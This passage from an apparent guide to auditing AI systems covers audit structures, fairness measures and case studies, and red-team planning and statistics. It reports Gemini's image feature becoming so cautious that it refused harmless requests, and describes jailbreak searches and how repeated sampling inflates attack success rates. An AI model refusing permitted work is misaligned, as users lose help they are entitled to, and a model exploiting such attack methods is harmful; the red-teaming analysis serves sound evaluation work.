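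At Microsoft, the image-model developers would be in the first line, and the Office of Responsible AI would probably fit best in the second. The company's responsible AI leaders brief a committee of the board on a programme they run themselves. An internal auditor could tell the same directors whether those briefings were accurate. Schuett found that big technology companies already had internal audit teams in 2022, but wrote that these often neglected AI's risks to society. Smaller AI laboratories usually had no such team.

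Auditors inside a product team can start early and cost little extra, but they share the team's managers and deadlines. Schuett warns that people who want to release a model may play down worrying test results, perhaps without realising it. They may also comply with a safety framework only superficially, because a finding that safeguards are inadequate could force a very expensive pause.

A separate function is better placed to report such problems, but it slows the work. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months. Few people are trained in both AI and auditing. Executives can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. If auditors come from the safety team, they may check controls they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off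 period.

There is little evidence that the full model works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the sample is small, and an audit may reassure managers without reducing the risk. Critics of the model also worry that when several groups share responsibility for a risk, none of them will take charge of it.

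Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which a chief audit executive inside the company plans the audits and brings in outside specialists for particular tests. This lets the company keep its most sensitive material with its own staff, although it takes more coordination. (Arranging access for outsiders raises further problems of its own.)

Audits are difficult to time under any arrangement. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would examine roughly one release in three. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for slow-changing matters such as board oversight, more frequent checks of models, and automated monitoring of controls such as access logs.

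It probably makes the most sense for product teams to test every release and for a separate audit team to repeat a sample of their tests. The auditors could choose the sample without warning and report the results directly to the board.

### What staff say gets in the way

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who do responsible AI work, though not all of them carry out audits. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Interviewees most commonly described organisations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. One recalled running into the question "Whose job is this?" Most interviewees lacked measures that captured the value of their work, and some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than missing ones.

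*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of AI ethics workers, found that policies were often disconnected from what companies did. Without firm support from leaders, the workers had to rely on personal influence and took personal risks when they pushed for changes. Participants in a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a project.

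Conditions seem to have improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Before 2023, staff often described tests for unfairness as improvised or absent, but more recent studies describe dedicated roles and established procedures. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

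The remaining obstacles directly affect audits. Staff still report too little training and uneven support from their organisations. It is often unclear who should write the documentation, which quickly goes out of date as models change, and some worry that documentation has become a box-ticking exercise. Microsoft reports that 99% of its employees have completed its latest business conduct training, which features responsible AI prominently. A general course like this can raise awareness, but it won't teach staff how to audit an image model.

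Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research, and only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The research is therefore good evidence that staff see more organised work around them, but only weak evidence that this work has made products safer.

Commercial pressure also persists. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, cites many studies in which people who argued for more responsible technology met resistance from their leaders. It also cites research in which the industry's fast, profit-driven pace discouraged staff from doing responsible AI work. An auditor should expect to hear the objection in the paper's title during scoping.

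### Common failures and their signs

An auditor, or somebody checking an old audit, can look for four common failures.

| Failure | Signs |
|---|---|
| The scope is too narrow | Only the developers chose the risks; the audit covers the model but not the product; a risk the company discusses elsewhere is absent without a reason |
| The audit begins after the release date is fixed | The launch announcement is older than the first test; every serious finding is due for repair "after launch"; no possible result would have delayed the release |
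| Findings have no owner | A finding names a department but no person or deadline; the same problem reappears in successive reports |
| Nobody tests again after a fix | The last test is older than the fix; an engineer's word was enough to close the finding |

Late audits do the most harm because the company no longer has its least expensive options. It can still redesign or abandon a product before launch, but once it has promised customers a date, auditors will be under pressure to recommend a warning label or another filter instead.

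Ordinary office tools can help with ownership of findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) includes interviews with four practitioners who worked at or with one e-commerce platform. One of them, a compliance lead, uses tickets, an AI governance platform and quarterly reports to track findings from tests before release. Another rates the severity of each reported failure. Interviews with four people connected to one company can't show what is normal in the industry, but an assessor elsewhere could ask for the same records and trace a few serious findings from discovery to repair.

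In a proper re-test, testers repeat the inputs that caused the original failure and then try new ones, in case the engineers fixed only the examples they had seen. After Microsoft added detectors to MAI-Image-1, it tested them on new inputs from a public benchmark. Microsoft does not report whether it also repeated the prompts that had exposed the weakness.

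## Measuring whether a system treats groups unequally

Before testing a system for unfairness, an auditor has to decide what equal treatment means. There are several reasonable definitions, and a system can satisfy one while failing another. The definitions are easiest to state for a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as a tool that picks job applicants for interview.

### Measures for yes-or-no decisions

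The simplest measure compares how often each group gets the favourable result. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected, and its selection-rate ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a hiring tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 35% ÷ 50% = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for employers, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of unlawful discrimination. The tool would have had to select at least 400 women to meet the guideline.

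An employer can calculate this ratio from ordinary records, but it doesn't account for whether the applicants were qualified. It can also hide large differences when a system approves nearly everyone. If a bank's system approves 99% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, even though the second group is rejected five times as often.

Other measures compare the system's answers with the truth. Equal error rates means the system makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. For the hiring tool, the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects, and the false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of qualified applicants it rejects. Equal predictive value means a "yes" is equally reliable for every group. Predictive value is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

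An employer can estimate predictive value by seeing how the people it hired performed. It can't calculate the error rates that way, because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. An auditor who wants those rates needs other evidence, such as assessments of a sample of applications by experts who haven't seen the tool's answers.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Half of group A is qualified, but only a fifth of group B is. These shares are the groups' base rates. The tool has the same miss rate and predictive value for both groups.

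| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Qualified ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Miss rate | Qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| Predictive value | Qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
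| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |

An unqualified person in group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified person in group B. The selection-rate ratio is 0.40, half the minimum under the four-fifths rule. Yet the company could truthfully report that its tool is equally reliable for both groups and overlooks equally few qualified candidates in each.

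Better engineering can't remove this conflict while the tool still makes mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the quantities are tied together by an equation:

False-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV the predictive value and FNR the miss rate. The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. To have a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups with the same miss rate, the tool would have to select 160 unqualified people from group B alongside the 160 qualified ones, which would lower its predictive value for group B from 80% to 50%.

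Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

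Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people who get a score of 70% have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximately meeting all three requires being close to one of those cases. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so a company can't avoid the problem by replacing the model with a panel of managers.

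Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over the others. The choice should depend on who suffers from a mistake. A false positive in hiring gives someone an undeserved interview, whereas one in court may keep a harmless person in prison. Chouldechova worked out the effect for a simple sentencing rule. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, and the false-positive rates are 20% in one group and 5% in another, people who would never have reoffended serve on average 1.8 months longer in the first group than in the second (12 × 0.15).

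The base rates may also be inaccurate. Records of reoffending usually count arrests rather than offences. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate that group's risk of reoffending. Past hiring decisions are similarly flawed as a record of who was qualified.

Sometimes the right decision is not to build the system, as when Google Cloud declined to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, its reviewers turned down many such proposals, and in 2020 the company paused all custom credit-scoring work. The pause was still in force when Google published the update.

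### How many cases a test needs

A fairness test also needs enough people in each group. Suppose a system's true error rate is 5% for one group and 7% for another. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist (5% significance). The standard approximation for the number of cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93] ÷ (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

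With 500 cases per group, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. A company that reports "no significant difference" from a test of that size has learned very little about whether its system treats the groups equally, but the result could falsely reassure people who read it in a model card. Testers would need more than 8,000 cases per group to tell 5% from 6%.

Unequal treatment is harder to measure for small groups. A random sample would need about 44,000 people to include 2,200 from a group that makes up 5% of users. Testers can use a smaller sample if they recruit extra people from small groups, but they have to plan this before they collect the data.

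### *Gender Shades* and what publicity changed

Large differences are much easier to find. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the classic outside audit of AI products, needed only 1,270 faces. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a photographed face as male or female. Google did not publicly offer such a product at the time.

Buolamwini and Gebru found that about 80% of the people in one existing collection of test photographs, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. A product could score well on either and still fail often on darker faces. They therefore built a new collection from the official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They had a dermatologist classify each person by skin type rather than race, because people of the same race can have very different skin tones. Google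 met a related problem with DermAssist, its tool for skin conditions. In 2021 Google reported that it needed to learn more about the darkest and lightest skin tones, although the tool performed well across self-reported ethnicities.

Microsoft's product had an error rate of 6.3% overall, but the rate was 0.0% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women, or about 56 of some 270 faces. Testing by sex alone would have shown an error rate of 10.7% for women, and testing by skin tone alone would have shown 12.9% for darker-skinned people, so neither would have revealed how badly the product did for darker-skinned women. The portraits from Africa were generally of lower quality than those from Europe, but this does not seem to fully explain the gap. The South African photographs were consistently posed and lit, and every one of Microsoft's errors on them was on a darker-skinned woman.

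The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months. Microsoft's overall error rate had fallen to about 0.5%, and its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, or about four misclassified faces.

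Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. The contrast with the named companies suggests that naming them made a difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and the named companies had received their results privately before the publicity began. Still, the audit shows that Microsoft could fix most of the problem within months once it had a reason to.

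The improvement also applied to only one task. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on matching photographs of the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Equal accuracy also doesn't settle whether a company should sell a product. In June 2020, after protests over racism in policing, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police until a federal law regulated it.

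### Chatbots and names

A face classifier gives one label, which testers can mark right or wrong, but there is no single correct answer when a chatbot suggests a career or writes a story. For chatbots, testers can instead change one detail about the user and see whether the response changes.

OpenAI used this method on ChatGPT, which can remember its users' names. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They used names associated with men and women and with four racial groups, and tested six models across millions of chats. Another language model then judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, as it might if the model advised John to become a doctor and Mary a nurse.

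A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a single pair of answers isn't enough to establish bias. The researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. If 3% of pairs favoured John for medicine and 2.5% favoured Mary, the net rate would be 0.5%. This removes random variation, but a net rate near zero shows only that stereotyped answers are about as common in both directions, not that they are rare.

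Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs across a random set of English prompts. When users asked for a story, however, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in the accuracy or clarity of answers. They also found that four finished models had roughly 3 to 12 times less bias on the tasks tested than earlier versions that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

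OpenAI's study was a serious attempt to measure fairness in ordinary use. It relied on private chats, so few outsiders could have done it and nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the figures, although other developers could copy the method. Human raters agreed closely with the AI judge on gender but less closely on race, so the low figures for racial stereotypes are weaker evidence. Changing a name also doesn't test whether ChatGPT responds differently to people's dialects or the subjects they raise.

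The study tested six models, all now old, for fairness to the person using the chatbot. It did not test how models rank other people's CVs for an employer, the situation that selection-rate ratios were designed for. A low stereotype rate in ChatGPT is therefore no evidence that a hiring tool built on the same model is fair.

### Political bias and the problem of the grader

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of whether the company's models treat people with different political views even-handedly. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The grader looked for answers that dismissed the user's view, inflamed it, presented the model's own opinions, covered only one side or refused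 to engage without good reason.

The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged ones, especially left-leaning ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

The 0.01% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one message in 1,000 were political, that rate across all answers would mean that up to 10% of the political answers were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the rarity of political questions contributes to the low figure, but readers can't calculate the rate of bias in political answers without knowing how rare those questions are.

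OpenAI also wrote the questions, reference answers and scoring rules, and its grader, GPT-5 thinking, was one of the models under test. The company used the reference answers to check the grader, but another developer's experience suggests that the choice of grader can affect the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares scores from its own model with scores from GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most in their scores for Meta's Llama 4. Microsoft also reports that its researchers found significant flaws in the common practice of using one AI system to judge another.

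Independent researchers have asked users instead. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. This measures something different from OpenAI's test. An accurate answer can seem slanted to somebody who dislikes the facts, so a company that optimised only for perceived neutrality might make its model less truthful. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low score from OpenAI's own grader as conclusive. Independent fairness tests of the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, seem to be scarce.

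### Gemini's images

Image generators raise a similar difficulty, because an auditor can count how many of 100 pictures of doctors show women but must still decide what the number should be. The target could be half, to match the population, or the share of women among practising doctors, which varies by country. A generator that reproduces the proportions in its training data may show fewer women than either. Microsoft lists "fair representation of people" among the subjects its internal benchmarks cover, but doesn't give a score or the target it uses.

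In February 2024, Google's attempt to correct a bias in image generation caused new errors. Image generators often produced mostly white faces when users did not specify a race, so Google had tuned the image feature in its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 then got images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for the founders of the United States produced similar results. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within about three weeks of launching the feature. It explained that the tuning had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August with a new image model.

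The faulty version would have looked like an improvement on a test that only measured the variety of faces in pictures of doctors. To catch the fault, testers needed at least two more sets of prompts. One would name the kind of person wanted, such as a white vet or a Black teacher, to check that the model complied. The other would ask for historical scenes where the facts limit who could appear. Testers also needed to count refusals separately for each group, since a model that draws Black families but refuses to draw white ones treats users unequally even if every picture it produces is fine.

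The same applies to other fairness fixes. If a company adjusts a hiring tool to raise its selection-rate ratio, the auditor should recalculate the error rates and predictive value, because changing the selection rates probably changes at least one of them.

### How much the companies publish

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft now appear to publish much less evidence on fairness than on severe risks. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered both. Fortune (2025) quotes Google's commitment that its reports on major new models should include safety test results and a discussion of "societal risks such as fairness and bias".

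OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points that OpenAI considers most important to know about the model's safety. They cover subjects such as hacking, resistance to jailbreaks, alignment and monitoring, but none concerns whether Astra treats demographic groups equally. The closest is stricter protection for users under 18, which deliberately treats one group differently. The list shows what OpenAI expects readers to care about, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped fairness tests. The evidence on other risks is also much more detailed than the evidence on fairness. For example, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests and bases one comparison of misaligned behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

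Google published a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is less helpful on fairness because its section on ethics and content safety refers readers to the previous model's card for the evaluation method. Microsoft's case study of its image models does not discuss whether the pictures represent different groups fairly. Outsiders have also compared disclosures on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out what seven developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reported about dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, and notes whether they gave numbers and baselines.

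The possibility that severe risks could kill thousands of people is a good reason to give them more space than fairness. Difficulty of measurement is not, because unequal treatment can occur every day and testers can count it. Estimates for severe risks are less certain. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

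A better defence for the companies is that a general-purpose model has no single use. OpenAI can't report a single selection-rate ratio for Astra, because the ratio depends on who applies for what and on how an employer uses the model's answers. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) addresses this problem by recommending that developers and deployers concentrate on gathering information instead of trying to enforce a particular fair outcome in advance. But the variety of uses is a reason to publish more, since people who use a model for a particular purpose need to know where it has already treated groups differently.

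A useful fairness entry in a system card could be short. It would list the task, the groups, the number of cases in each group, the measure the company chose, the result it would have considered unacceptable, and the actual result with its margin of error. If an AI model did the grading, the entry would also include how often people agreed with its grades. An employer that uses the evaluated model to rank applicants would still have to calculate its own selection rates, because only the employer knows who applied and who got an interview.

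## Planning a red-team exercise and reading its results

A fairness test measures how a system treats people in ordinary use, while red-teamers choose inputs that seem likely to bring out its worst behavior. One harmful answer proves that the system can produce such answers, but a long run of harmless ones proves much less. How much it proves depends on decisions the team made before it started.

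### The steps in order

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to release a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. The red team first has to define the harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of Microsoft's AI Red Team, recommends starting from possible real-world damage and working back to how it might happen. For the pharmacy, the harm might be that the chatbot recommends more than the maximum safe dose. Two graders could agree on whether an answer does that, but they might disagree about what counts as "unsafe medical content". The pharmacy should also decide before testing how many such answers would delay the launch.

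The definition should include who triggers the harm. Microsoft's red team simulates ordinary users as well as attackers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user gets it by accident. For a pharmacy, a parent who mistypes a child's weight may be a greater danger than a hacker.

Testers should be chosen according to the harms being tested for. The pharmacy needs pharmacists, people who speak its customers' languages and someone who knows software security. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI chose testers this way. For GPT-4 it prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. They also warn that seeing a model early may give outside testers an unfair advantage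 in their own research or business.

The team then chooses which version to test. Testing a model without safeguards shows what the model itself can do, which is useful early on, but the results may be out of date by launch. Testing a finished product with its safeguards on shows what risk remains. Only the released product has every protection, including account monitoring, and by then the public is already using it. The pharmacy should at least test the finished chatbot, because the fault may lie outside the model. In one Microsoft operation, the weak point of a video-processing product was an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have given an attacker access to internal systems.

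Time and money affect what testers find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares six publicly reported exercises. Crowdworkers and visitors to a live event had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some testers kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. In two other cases, red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release. The pharmacy could give each tester a list of harms and a minimum time for each, so that testers also try the difficult ones. The budget also has to cover repairs, a second round of tests and support for testers who spend their days reading disturbing material.

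During the exercise, testers should record every attempt, including those that fail. OpenAI usually asks for the full exchange, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. A good log also has the date, version and settings. Testers often leave out failed attempts because they seem uninteresting, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without them.

Graders then compare each answer with the definition. Existing rules will not cover every answer, so the company has to decide whether to write new ones. For example, when red-teamers tested GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built a safeguard against other voices and an automated test for them.

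Someone must be responsible for fixing the problems a red team finds. Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them. This keeps the testers from judging their own fixes, but it also means that even an excellent red-team report may not lead to any changes.

Finally, the team tests again. If the pharmacy's chatbot gave the dangerous dose in one run out of 20, an unrepaired version would pass a single retry 95% of the time. It would pass 59 independent retries in a row less than 5% of the time, so the team needs about 60 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen. The team should also try new wordings of the question and check that the chatbot still answers harmless questions about doses. Because a repair can introduce a new fault, Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and repair,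 which Bullwinkel and colleagues call "break-fix cycles".

### What people, programs and outside experts find

Human testers are best at finding harms that nobody has listed yet. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a relative or spoke of harming themselves, and judged whether the chatbot's replies could make things worse, which they couldn't have determined from any existing benchmark. But human testers are slow and expensive, and they can't try enough variations to estimate how often a rare failure happens.

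Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates test inputs, sends them to a system and scores the answers. The toolkit moved the team from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation. For the AI agent in Google's Chrome browser, security researchers write a varied set of attacks and language models expand on them. Attacks generated this way mostly stay close to the ideas people supplied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI graders good enough for simple jobs such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they turned to specialists.

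Outside experts bring that specialist knowledge. For instance, scientists have tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop biological experiments. Outsiders also have less reason than employees to want a launch to go well, but they know less about how the system works. Their job is getting harder because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, testers need more expertise to judge a more capable model's answers and more effort to make a robust model fail.

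All three companies have a gap in language coverage. Microsoft trained its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, then tested them in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safe behaviour carried over surprisingly well, but all four languages are widely written, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that languages with less training data need further study.

Human and automated testing work best in sequence. Human testers of DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual images and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, and used these to build automated tests that it could run on later versions. An assessor can ask a company to trace one finding from the person who first noticed it to the automated test that now covers it.

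### How much the companies test

Microsoft has had an AI Red Team since 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Microsoft says the team carried out more than 100 in 2025. That year, the company also hired ten firms with general red-teaming skills and worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons.

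Those 100 operations and the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that Microsoft reviewed before release don't show what share the red team tested. The operations took place in calendar 2025, while the reviews ran from July 2025 to June 2026, so the periods share only six months. The units also differ, because one operation can cover several products, as the earlier figures show, and one risky product may need several operations. The red team concentrates on new and high-impact technology, so it would have no reason to examine every minor feature. The true share could be well above or below the 4% obtained by dividing the two numbers.

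Google's Content Adversarial Red Team works mainly by hand, with support from automated attacks. Its 350 exercises in 2025 covered text, audio, images, video and agents. A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of product. Google has also built a sandbox that imitates the internet, where an agent can misbehave without harming anyone. Google doesn't define an "exercise", so nobody can tell whether its 350 exercises involved more work than Microsoft's 100 operations.

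OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since DALL-E 2 in 2022. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that it also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The hours are counted in units of one Nvidia A100 chip, so the search was equivalent to roughly a month of work for 1,000 A100s. That is a large effort, but to judge its results, a reader would also want to know how many jailbreaks the search found and whether it was finding fewer by the end.

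| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: 100+ operations, 2025 | Projects by the AI Red Team | Which releases they covered, and what they found |
| Microsoft: nearly 2,500 reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Products and features reviewed before release | How many of them the red team tested |
| Google: 350+ exercises, 2025 | Tests by one content team | The size of an exercise; the products tested |
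| OpenAI: 700,000+ GPU hours, GPT-5.6 | Computing spent on automated attacks | The number and severity of the jailbreaks |
| OpenAI: nearly 200 early-access partners, GPT-5.5 | Organisations or people who gave feedback on real uses | Whether any of them tried to make the model fail |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which mentions the partners in the same sentence as its red-teaming for cybersecurity and biology, so a hurried reader could mistake the partners for red-teamers.

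To measure coverage, a company would list its releases and the serious harms each could cause, then report the share of release-harm pairs that someone tested before launch, along with the hours spent and the languages used. That share can't be calculated from any of the published counts.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes two parts of the company's External Red Team Alliance, announced in July 2026. The first is unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents, and the second is a network of specialists, which Microsoft is still building, who will take part in red-teaming directly. The laboratories can study what they like and don't have to test Microsoft's products. This is good for their independence, but it also means that the gifts are not evidence that outsiders have examined any particular Microsoft system.

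The sums are modest. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for a laboratory at the University of Washington. If all 18 recipients got that much, the total would be $450,000. Microsoft formed the alliance because, it acknowledges, no single internal team can fully supply the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find many of the most serious failures.

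### What a run without failures proves

If the pharmacy's testers make 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous dose out of the chatbot and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate limit. A limit of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 unsuccessful attempts, and one in a million takes about three million.

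This works only if the attempts are independent. If the testers asked each of 30 questions ten times, they made 300 attempts but may have learned little more than they would have from 30. In the worst case, where the chatbot responds the same way to every repeat, the upper limit is nearly 10%.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Testing three hundred questions in English about adult doses provides almost no evidence about answers to questions in Polish about children. The pharmacy can't predict harm by multiplying the 1% by its monthly number of customers, because red-teamers deliberately ask more dangerous questions than customers do.

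Small success rates matter because a determined user can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If a company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts, an attacker still has about a 63% chance of getting through within 100 tries. Suspending an account after ten suspicious attempts lowers the attacker's chance on that account to about 10%. Readers therefore need to consider a refusal rate together with the company's rules on repeated attempts.

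Two quite different systems can have the same average failure rate. Suppose testers try 100 harmful requests on two systems, and each system complies with 1% of attempts on average. System A has a 1% chance of complying with any request, while system B always complies with one request and never with the other 99. After 100 attempts at every request, system A will have complied at least once with about 63 of them, and system B with one. System B's fault is also much easier to find and repair. Readers can't distinguish the two systems from a single percentage, so the company should publish results for each request, or at least for each type of harm.

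### Comparing attack success rates

Companies often summarize a red-team exercise as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden result. People then use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a fix worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, argues that the evidence often can't support such claims.

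Testers count successes differently, so their success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two ways of attacking Llama 2, a model from Meta. The newer method's reported success rate was 89%, against 31% for the older one. But the original researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with the newer method and judged the one that looked most harmful, while they generated only one final answer with the older method. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would contain at least one success 98% of the time.

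They also put plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without using any special attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In another study, which used a slightly different grading system, the best of 17 sophisticated methods had reached 88% on the same model. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

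The requests can be poorly chosen. That other study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would get an attack success rate of 100%, even though it might have broken the policy only once.

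Graders make mistakes as well, and they can make different mistakes on different systems. The measured rate depends on the true rate, the share of real successes the grader catches and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags:

Measured rate = true rate × share caught + (1 − true rate) × share wrongly flagged

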